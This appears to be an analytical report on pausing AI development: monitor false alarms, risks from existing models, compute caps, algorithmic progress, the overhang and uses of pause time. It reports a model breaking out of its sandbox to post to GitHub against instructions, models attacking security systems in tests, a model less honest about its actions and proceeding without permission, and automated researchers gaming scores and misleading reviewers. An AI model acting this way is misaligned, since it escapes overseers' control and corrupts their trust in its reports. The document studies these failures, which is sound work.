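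The engineers also need to reduce false alarms. Suppose misbehaviour is as rare as in Anthropic's test records, at about one incident in 35,000 runs. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would raise about 350 false alarms for each real incident, and staff would need 175 hours to check them at half an hour each. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce this to about 18 hours. To do so, the engineers have to study a great deal of one model's ordinary work. If development continued at full speed, they would have to refit the detectors after four months and again after eight, because a new model's internal activity is different.

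OpenAI expanded its monitoring requirement within weeks in the summer of 2026. It first required the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. On 7 August, after deciding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. By November it was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

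A year at full speed also has advantages. New models can be better investigators, and developers often improve safeguards when they release a new model. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. At the end of the year, the full-speed team would probably have a more capable monitor, while the paused team would have a better-tested one for an older model.

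The paused team's gains depend on whether its knowledge still applies once development resumes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a 12-month pause that starts immediately. It finds that if only half of the safety knowledge is usable for later systems, the resulting reduction in the chance of catastrophe is about a quarter smaller than if all of it carries over. In that model, the pause would still be worth a good deal.

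A badly drafted pause could hinder this work. OpenAI repaired its long-running model partly by training it further, which a ban on all reinforcement learning would have prevented. Any pause on training probably needs an exception for repairs, with a limit on how much more capable the repaired model may become.

### The models that already exist

Halting AI development leaves existing systems running. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the legal power to interrupt AI agents, notes that OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, covers stopping only as a halt to further development. The framework relies on containing a misaligned model that is already running rather than interrupting it.

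During a pause companies can run many more copies of the models they have, partly because chips reserved for training become free. The expected number of unauthorised actions that nobody catches is

N × p × m

where N is the number of runs, p is the share of runs in which the model attempts something unauthorised, and m is the share of attempts the monitor misses. Take 10 million runs a month and the rate of one in 35,000 again. A monitor that misses 3% of attempts would let through about nine a month, and one that misses 1% about three. But if the number of runs triples over the year, the better monitor also lets through nine. The rate is probably too high for ordinary work, since it comes from hacking tests in misconfigured environments, but the proportions would be the same at a lower one.

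Companies can also give the same model more to do. A model that drafts payments for an accountant can be allowed to make them itself a month later, with no further training. An error that the accountant would have fixed in a minute then costs money. Better tools and methods can also make an existing model more capable.

Theft is more serious. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It used two such flaws during OpenAI's tests. Anyone who stole its weights could run it without OpenAI's monitoring. A stolen model stays close to the frontier for as long as a pause lasts, whereas at full speed it soon falls behind the newest models, including those that defenders use. But companies can use the pause to protect their models better. Amodei cited the security of model weights as one reason for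 delaying Anthropic's next pretraining run, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

OpenAI distinguishes misuse by malicious people from unauthorised actions by the model, and notes that unauthorised actions can do harm before release as well as after. A pause gives malicious users more time to look for ways around a model's refusals, and the developer more time to block them.

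The table shows how far a pause in each kind of work reduces these risks.

| What stops | More capable models | More copies | More tools and authority | Theft | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Reduced, after a delay | Not reduced, and may grow as chips become free | Not reduced | Existing models still exposed | Existing models still available |
| Reinforcement learning | Reduced almost at once | Not reduced, and may grow as chips become free | Not reduced | Existing models still exposed | Existing models still available |
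| Release | Not reduced inside the company | Reduced for the new model | Reduced for customers' use of the new model | Slightly reduced, since fewer people have access | Reduced for the new model |
| Use with tools | Not reduced directly | Copies can still run, but do less damage | Greatly reduced | Reduced only where a model would copy itself out | Automated attacks reduced, harmful advice not |

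OpenAI and Anthropic tried versions of all four in 2026. Anthropic moved its pretraining run from November to January and kept its existing models available. While OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs were on hold in August, it continued smaller training runs and work on customer products (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to train future models from the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet until it had reviewed each workload.

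The restriction on tools is the only one of the four that directly limits what existing models can do to the outside world. It would also affect customers the most, because they pay for agents that can act. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt, want the halt to cover pretraining, later training and deployment together. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also plans for an emergency stage before any pause, in case a model has already escaped from its developer. They are right to treat that case separately, since a halt to training would do nothing about the escaped copy.

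### Where development stops

A pause preserves whatever oversight people have when it begins. Suppose engineers can follow what AI agents do only up to a certain level of capability. If development stops below that level, they can keep following the agents throughout the pause. If it stops above that level, they won't be able to follow the agents unless someone finds a better method. The pause gives researchers time to look for one, but they may not succeed.

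Oversight of Astra, for example, has already been partly lost. Astra can probably do about half an hour of skilled work without writing down its reasoning, and a pause starting now would not change that. Researchers might learn to read more of its internal activity instead. Until they do, anyone who relies on its written reasoning will still miss the reasoning it doesn't write down.

Developers could go back to an earlier model. If Astra turned out to be impossible to oversee, OpenAI could withdraw it and return its customers to Sol. That works as long as customers can manage without the newer model and nobody has stolen or published its weights. Barnett and Scher therefore ask how far dangerous models could spread before a global halt became impossible, and warn that "humanity loses" if the world stops too late.

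Stopping earlier is not safer in every respect, however. OpenAI built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. In Astra's system card, OpenAI also reported that the newer model was much more resistant to instructions hidden in the material it reads. Some of this improvement may be because Astra recognised that it was being tested. But if the improvement is mostly real, a pause at Sol would have kept the worse-behaved model in use.

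The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse again. It was less honest with users about what it had done and more inclined to continue without permission. The best point at which to pause therefore depends on how models behave and how well people can monitor them, as well as on how capable they are. It also depends on what researchers could learn from the models available during the pause.

### Aligned but beyond control

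Most of these risks come from models doing things their developers don't want. In its November essay, OpenAI also warns that people may be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding.

The essay does not spell out the reasoning, but it might go like this. People correct a system when they notice that its decisions are not what they want, which requires understanding those decisions well enough to compare them with the alternatives. If they cannot understand them, they have to ask the system whether anything is wrong. A perfectly aligned system would answer honestly and would stop if they told it to, but they would depend on it to know when to tell it to stop. People also disagree and change their minds, so the system would have to work out what they want on questions they cannot understand. They would still have the off switch, but the system's advice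 would largely determine when they used it.

One objection is that people can often check an answer they could not have found. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The question was still unsettled in 2026, when OpenAI announced that its long-running model had disproved the conjecture. Mathematicians who could not have found the disproof can still check it line by line.

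The same model also found a better way to reduce the size of the adjustments made towards the end of a training run. It did so in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Other entrants found that the method worked and used it in a series of record entries that cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. They could measure the result whether or not they could have invented the method.

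But OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, while the contest's instructions asked for entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to isolate it, then posted its entry on GitHub. Anyone could check that the method worked, but they couldn't tell from that how the entry had reached GitHub. The episode shows that people can verify a system's results without controlling what it does to produce or publish them. It is not an example of what OpenAI fears, because this model was clearly not perfectly aligned.

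Many decisions cannot be checked quickly. If an AI system planned a country's energy supply for 30 years, or chose among several designs for its successor, people might not learn for years whether it had chosen well, and they would never see what the alternatives would have led to. OpenAI's claim does not hold for every system that people cannot understand, but it is convincing for those put in charge of decisions like these.

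In his second essay, Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back. Developers cannot yet reliably see inside a model well enough to follow its reasons. If they could, OpenAI's argument would be much weaker, because people can understand many decisions that they could not have made themselves. With a pause at today's level, some human expert could at least still check most of what AI does, given enough time.

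### Control that people give away

People can also lose control of systems they understand quite well if they let them make decisions and stop checking those decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that organisations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to say no. They distinguish technical control, the ability to monitor and stop a system, from institutional control, which means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A pause in training helps mainly with technical control.

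An insurer might use a model to draft decisions on claims, with staff approving each one. After a few months with hardly any errors, it might let the model approve small claims by itself, then large ones, and move the claims staff to other jobs. A year later, it could still switch the model off in a minute, but thousands of customers would be left waiting for money, with nobody able to handle their claims. All of this could happen during a complete halt to training.

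Agents can also outlast their purpose. An agent stores its instruction but not the reason for it, so it may keep running after the person who set it up has moved on. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents in use, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. The survey was done for a company that sells control tools, and the researchers treat the figures as rough.

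Competition encourages people to delegate more to AI. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz argues that even if researchers solved alignment, people would hand AI systems more and more authority, because each step benefits whoever takes it. A pause might add to this pressure. If an insurer and its rivals all use the same model, and no better one is coming, one way to get ahead is to let the model do more with less supervision.

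Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it. They also want evidence that someone has used or tested the power to stop it. The insurer would have to regularly justify keeping its claims agent, and keep enough trained staff to get through a day without it. It could also do this while AI progress continues rapidly, but renewal decisions are easier for the owner in a pause, because the model under review is the same one that has handled claims since the last renewal.

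## What keeps advancing during a pause

A ban on new training runs does not stop all AI progress. A model can perform better without further training if someone improves the software around it or gives it more computing power for each task. For example, an insurer's claims agent may do its job better by the time its contract is renewed, even if the model is the same. Under such a ban, researchers also continue to find cheaper ways to train models, and factories continue to make more chips.

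### The same model in better software

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model got two very different scores on the same test. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with no retraining in between, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that shows the model each game and passes on its moves) and 99.9% with another.

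The lower score comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes Astra selects. The higher score comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed. It preserves Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

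*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect, which OpenAI had already noticed in July. OpenAI staff looked through GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. With both settings switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

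Using more computing power per task also helps, though less predictably. On the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, but it scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none, twice its score at low effort. With OpenAI's features, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so better software improved its score more than extra reasoning did.

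These scores show that a test can badly underestimate a model if the software around it is poor. During a pause, regulators would have to retest existing models whenever that software improved. But Astra's 37-point gain does not measure progress over time, because the standard harness left out two features that customers already had. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and already switches both features on in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The gain can't be repeated on this test, because the score is now close to the maximum. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

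TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compared with Astra's 99.9%, came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol, and OpenAI's software then added 37. A pause in training would prevent gains from new models but not gains from the software used to run them.

Nobody knows how much better software could make today's models perform. Astra can write some of that software itself. In another test, where it could run its own code, it built a program for navigating a maze, then one for fighting and one for predicting where patrols would move. The easy improvements probably run out if the model never changes, but developers have rarely kept one model at the frontier long enough to find out. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that if extra computing per task could make a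 model dangerous, governments might have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. He adds that this much computing may only be possible on large clusters of chips, which governments would be monitoring anyway.

### A cap that weakens every year

A pause has to define the training it forbids, and several proposals do so by the amount of computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals that would make training illegal above a set limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest, at 10^24, is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

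A cap like this limits how many operations developers use, but not how much they get out of them. Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, lets them reach the same capability with less computing. If methods become r times as efficient each year, then after t years a cap of C FLOP permits what would at first have required

C × r^t

The result depends heavily on r, as the table shows.

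| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 1.7 times the cap | 3.7 times | 14 times |
| 2.1-fold | 4.4 times | 41 times | 1,700 times |
| 3-fold | 9 times | 243 times | 59,000 times |
| 10-fold | 100 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

The strictest and loosest of the four caps differ by a factor of a thousand. At threefold a year, the strictest would take a little over six years to become as permissive as the loosest is today. At 1.3-fold, it would take 26 years.

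Regulators could lower the cap to compensate. With threefold gains each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years. The number of chips that people may own without inspection would also have to fall. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities, but after three years at that rate the equivalent limit would be less than one chip. They fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

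Starting with a low cap gains time. Frontier models of 2025 used 10 to 100 times as much computing as the draft treaty would allow. If the computing needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, it would take two to four years before anyone could legally train their equal. Steady progress also gives regulators some warning, but a breakthrough might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.

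### How fast training methods improve

The usual estimate is that language model training becomes three times as efficient each year. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, quotes three estimates between three- and fourfold. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one measures the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, another is derived from falling prices, and the third is a guess by Amodei.

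Other estimates are far higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing, and finds reductions of between 2-fold and 400-fold. The median is about tenfold a year, but the researchers have few examples and call the method "quite unreliable". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves every two months. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached it with the least computing up to that time, then averages the lines using weights chosen by the author's judgement.

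The two higher estimates measure how cheaply someone can match a model that already exists. Matching a model is probably easier than advancing the frontier, because latecomers can copy published methods and train on the existing model's answers. The estimates are therefore more relevant to how soon a small group could build its own Astra than to how soon anyone could surpass it. Both matter in a pause, but a small group matching Astra is mainly a problem of keeping dangerous models from spreading.

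The lowest estimate comes from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more computing they needed. Together, the improvements they tested cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Even with a generous allowance for untested improvements, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold in small models, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in Ho and colleagues' study.

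Their explanation is that some improvements save more compute in larger runs. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an older design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to runs of about 10^22 FLOP, in line with the trend among notable models in 2023, gives a saving of about 350-fold. The progress they could reconstruct comes to 2.1-fold a year, and most of it is due to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. In very small runs, the gain over ten years may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year.

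That last rate doesn't apply directly to a pause, because it describes runs of around 10^16 FLOP and the draft treaty allows runs 100 million times as large. Improvements that only help at large scale would still help in runs below that cap. Threefold a year is a reasonable planning figure, but anyone drafting a cap should also check what happens at tenfold, since the evidence doesn't rule it out.

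### Research without large experiments

These rates come from years when companies could run experiments of almost any size. A ban on large experiments might slow research, and Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to estimate by how much. He listed 36 innovations used in two openly published families of models, Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek, and worked out how much computing the original researchers had used for each. Half would have been possible with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, or on eight H100s. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/25,000 of the draft treaty's cap.

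His method misses failed experiments, which published papers leave out and which may have used much more computing than the successes. It also often misses the later work of confirming that an idea holds up in a large model. He left out reinforcement learning and the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On the other hand, researchers who had less computing would use it more carefully. The computing behind a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might slow research more in future. He projects that the median innovation would use 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

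*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found, in experiments on small models, that improvements effective at any scale together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. Restricting hardware may therefore slow progress but cannot prevent all of it.

Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on computing to hold research back more. They found that inventing the transformer took little computing, but that small experiments showed only a fraction of its value. Under a cap, someone might invent a comparable design and not recognize its value, because in small experiments it would look no better than dozens of others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also reports that many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, but notes that no public evidence establishes how much frontier research depends on computing.

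A cap would probably slow research, but much of it would continue. AI systems are likely to do much of the research by the time any treaty takes effect, so how much continues may soon depend less on people. Existing models could test many small ideas at once on chips that companies no longer need for training. This is one reason to expect a pause starting in 2027 to slow research less than one starting in 2023 would have.

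Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is a small real example. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time, but not nearly all of it. If efficiency triples each year, six weeks of research at the normal pace would make the postponed run about 14% more efficient.

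### Chips and the overhang

Chips also accumulate while training has stopped. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in November 2026 that shipments by Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, had doubled in one quarter to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Even without further growth, Broadcom would ship the equivalent of 16 million H100s over a two-year pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a pause between two rival countries, assumes that total computing power keeps doubling every six months. That fourfold yearly growth is a little slower than the fivefold yearly growth in the computing used for the largest training runs.

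Capability that could be reached quickly after a pause, because chips and methods accumulated during it, is called an overhang. Its possible size is easy to calculate. If computing power grows k-fold a year and training methods become r times as efficient, the first run after a pause of T years could have

(k × r)^T

times the effective computing of the last run before it. With chip production continuing, k is 4. With production frozen, k is 1. The table uses threefold algorithmic progress in both cases.

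| Length of pause | Chip production continues | Chip production frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12-fold | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 144-fold | 9-fold |
| 5 years | About 250,000-fold | 243-fold |

At these growth rates, the figures are upper bounds for companies that devote the same share of their chips to training as before. A company that moved chips from serving customers to training could go somewhat higher. The figures also assume that research loses nothing without large experiments, that companies buy chips as fast as before, and that the first training run after the pause can use all the gains at once. In practice, developers would have to find out which of their new methods work at full scale.

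Two years without a pause would also have brought a 144-fold increase at the same rates. The jump can therefore bring AI back to where it would have been, but not beyond. At these rates, the ninefold increase with frozen chip production equals about 11 months of ordinary progress.

Whether better methods add to the jump in capability when a pause ends depends on what the pause forbids. If developers may still train new models with up to as much computing power as the latest ones used, better methods make those models gradually more capable during the pause, and only the accumulated chips add to the jump. If no one may train a new frontier model, both the methods and the chips add to it.

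In Gan's model, the overhang makes progress faster after a pause. Quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles the pace of progress, so after a two-year pause a company has 16 times the computing and progresses four times as fast from the same starting point. An advance that would have taken six months then takes about six weeks. This could be nearly as bad for the people checking the models as a sudden jump in capability.

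### A sudden jump instead of gradual progress

*Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes opponents' argument that a pause would be worse than doing nothing. Gradual progress, they argue, lets people find and fix problems in relatively simple systems before they have to deal with advanced ones. A pause might slow research slightly but would not slow hardware at all, so when it ended, every company would rush to use the accumulated advances.

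If companies would otherwise have released a new model every four months, a two-year pause would cover six models, each with about 2.3 times the effective compute of the one before. When the pause ended, companies could go straight to the sixth. Safeguards built for the old model might fail on it, and nobody would have seen the five in between. The objection is serious, because failures like those of 2026 came as a surprise even when the steps between models were much smaller.

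Restarting in stages deals with this most directly. If the rules raise the cap by a factor of 2.3 at a time, with tests in between, people still get to see the intermediate models. This works whether the extra capability comes from chips or from methods, as long as regulators measure both. But the chips and methods remain available, and skipping a stage remains tempting. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, predicted that countries outside the pause would begin to catch up and that this pressure would make a gradual restart hard.

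A pause that covers chips and research as well as training reduces the overhang itself. As the table shows, over two years, freezing chip production alone would cut the possible jump from 144-fold to ninefold, and stopping research alone would cut it to 16-fold. Only doing both would remove it. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, supports limits on both but concedes that limits on research would be harder to enforce because software is harder to trace than hardware. Unlike a ban on training, a freeze on chips would hurt hospitals and banks, which need chips to run the models they already have. Chips that cannot train large models would reduce that harm if engineers could make them tamper-proof.

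Belrose, whom PauseAI quotes, estimated that better hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times as fast after ten years, or about 1.3-fold a year for the same money. Most of the growth in Gan's fourfold figure must therefore come from companies spending more. If a pause made them spend less, the overhang would be much smaller. If spending stayed level while chips improved 1.3-fold and methods threefold each year, a two-year pause would leave a possible jump of about 15-fold.

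Companies might well spend less during a pause, because much of their spending is a bet on models that a pause would forbid. But people also use chips to run existing models, and demand for those models may continue to grow. Anthropic's shares were up about 10% on the day it announced a delay of at least six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, but this is weak evidence of how investors would react to a stop of several years. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett expects that some governments might push spending up by stockpiling chips before a ban took effect. Lower investment would help limit the build-up of chips, but a treaty shouldn't depend on a prediction about how companies will behave.

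PauseAI's other reply is that development should not restart until people know how to build safe AI, however long that takes. This would be a complete answer if people could be sure they knew how, but their evidence would come mostly from models at the old level. They would still need to raise the cap in stages to find out whether their methods worked on new ones.

None of this helps much if a pause ends earlier than planned, for example because a treaty collapses. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, thought that an indefinite pause would either end that way, releasing the whole overhang at once, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to maintain. A collapse would not lift the pause in stages, so only limits on chips and research that were already working would make the jump smaller. A six-month pause could leave at most a 3.5-fold jump even without such limits,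 so going without them is safer in a six-month pause than in a five-year one.

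## What the time must be used for, and how much is needed

The longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump that could follow it, so anyone proposing a long one has to explain what the time is for. Amodei thinks nobody could have done so in 2023. That year's models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, manipulation or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

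By September 2026 he had changed his mind. Models now do all of these things, so researchers can study real failures instead of imagining them. He also thinks the work has become more urgent, because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI is speeding up its own development. He wants a slowdown rather than a pause, but the work is much the same in either case. The Indian Express lists his four uses for the time: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing.

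### Four uses of the time

Operational excellence means running AI systems carefully from day to day. Engineers have to isolate tests properly, keep records of what agents do, and make sure someone reads the alerts and can act on them. Lapses in this work contributed to the incidents of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic, but fixing them requires no scientific discovery. During a pause, engineers could repair these safeguards without new models putting more strain on them. To test the repairs, a company could stage incidents without warning its staff. The repairs would be successful if staff repeatedly noticed, understood and stopped the incidents within hours.

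Outsiders would also need to see the results. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singles out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that good operations can achieve as much as Amodei hopes. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for where the company is heading.

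Developers lack alignment training methods that reliably make each model better behaved than the last. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, behaved worse than its predecessor. During a pause, researchers could train many copies of one model in different ways and track their behavior for months. The research would succeed if a method reduced a failure in situations its designers had never seen and the improvement survived further reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks.

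Interpretability is further behind. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei bet strongly that it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. A two-year pause starting now would end before 2030, the early end of that range, so the research would have to speed up to finish in time. It might, because in October 2026 researchers claimed that individual neurons in a model mostly have a single meaning each, and that labelling them one by one is practical. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thought people had overreacted to the claim but that it made the task look substantially easier.

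Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into readable parts, after methods that were simpler and took less compute did better. Even someone who knows what every neuron stands for still has to work out how the neurons combine to produce a decision. A fair test would be to plant hidden goals in some copies of a model and ask a separate team to find them by examining only the model's internals. To pass, the team would have to find nearly all the hidden goals and wrongly flag few of the copies without one.

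Developers need tests that models do not recognise as tests and that run long enough to reveal slow failures. A pause would give them time to develop and run these tests. A clean result would not prove much, since a poor test can also miss problems. It would be more convincing if testers predicted how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, and monitoring over the next few months showed that the prediction was about right.

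### Work that people can share and work that takes its own time

More researchers or AI systems can speed up only some of this work. Thousands of copies of a model can read transcripts or label neurons at the same time, but engineers cannot test a repair before making it, or make it before they know what went wrong.

Suppose the work includes S months of steps that must follow one another and P months of work that people can divide. With k times the original labour, it takes

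T = S + P/k

If S is 12 and P is 24, one team needs 36 months. With four times the labour, it needs 18.

| Labour | Sequential work | Divisible work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 2.4 months | 14.4 months |
| 100 times | 12 months | 0.24 months | 12.24 months |

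A company cannot finish in less than 12 months, however much labour it adds. The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that ten times as many researchers get ten times as much done.

If the models that need these safeguards would otherwise arrive in ten months, the original team would need a delay of 26 months, and a team with four times the labour would need eight. Even unlimited labour would require a two-month delay. So hiring people and using AI is a good alternative to a long pause if most of the remaining work is divisible, but only more time will help if most of it is sequential.

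More chips can speed up only part of testing. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 35,000 runs, testers need about 105,000 runs. With enough chips, they can do all the runs at once. But if the failure appears only after an agent has been working for four weeks, the runs still take four weeks, and three rounds of testing and repair take at least 12 weeks.

AI can also shorten some sequential steps, by writing code or analysing results faster than a person would. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems nobody fully trusts, distinguishes this serial acceleration from parallel acceleration. The reader also criticises measures such as the share of work done by AI, because having AI changes what work a company takes on. We therefore can't infer how much shorter a pause could be from Anthropic's report that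 Claude led 26% of its research.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI can already do some of the divisible work. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned teams of five to fix one failure at a time in small, openly available models. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it makes Claude.

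They chose ten failures that public tests can measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a disguised request gets the model to help with something harmful
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the material a model reads
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
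- reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

Four other agents first surveyed the published research. Each automated researcher then chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the outcome. The researchers shared their results and repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to train on answers from a stronger model, and a monitor checked their code.

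For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A method's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five tests, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 43%. A method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero overall. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

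For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. It still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

To compare this with human work, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not see a score and try again, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also started 30 automated runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than runs in which the AI chose its own direction.

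The costs matter more for a pause. Five automated researchers working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the chips used for training. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour, so the same amount would pay for about 6.4 hours of one person's work.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The count includes only cheating that the monitor caught, and the AI was not trying hard to hide it.

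Another experiment more closely resembles what developers would need after a pause, when existing AI would help align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to improve the model, so the 65% score is probably inflated.

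The study does not show that AI can align much more capable systems. Its methods need a test to aim at, and there are no tests for undiscovered failures. When the automated researchers aimed at a single test, the improvement did not generalise, so someone has to choose several good tests. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They expect progress to slow when a failure appears only over days of work, because each experiment then takes far longer than half an hour.

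Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry most about work that nobody can easily check. Even if no AI sabotages the research and it produces a proposed solution, the results could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. A team that missed these errors would resume development believing it had succeeded, whereas it would know to wait if it had found no solution.

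A pause may not need to be long to address failures that have good tests, since AI can try hundreds of methods in days. Most of the pause would be spent discovering new failures, building tests for them, and checking research that has no simple score.

### When to pause

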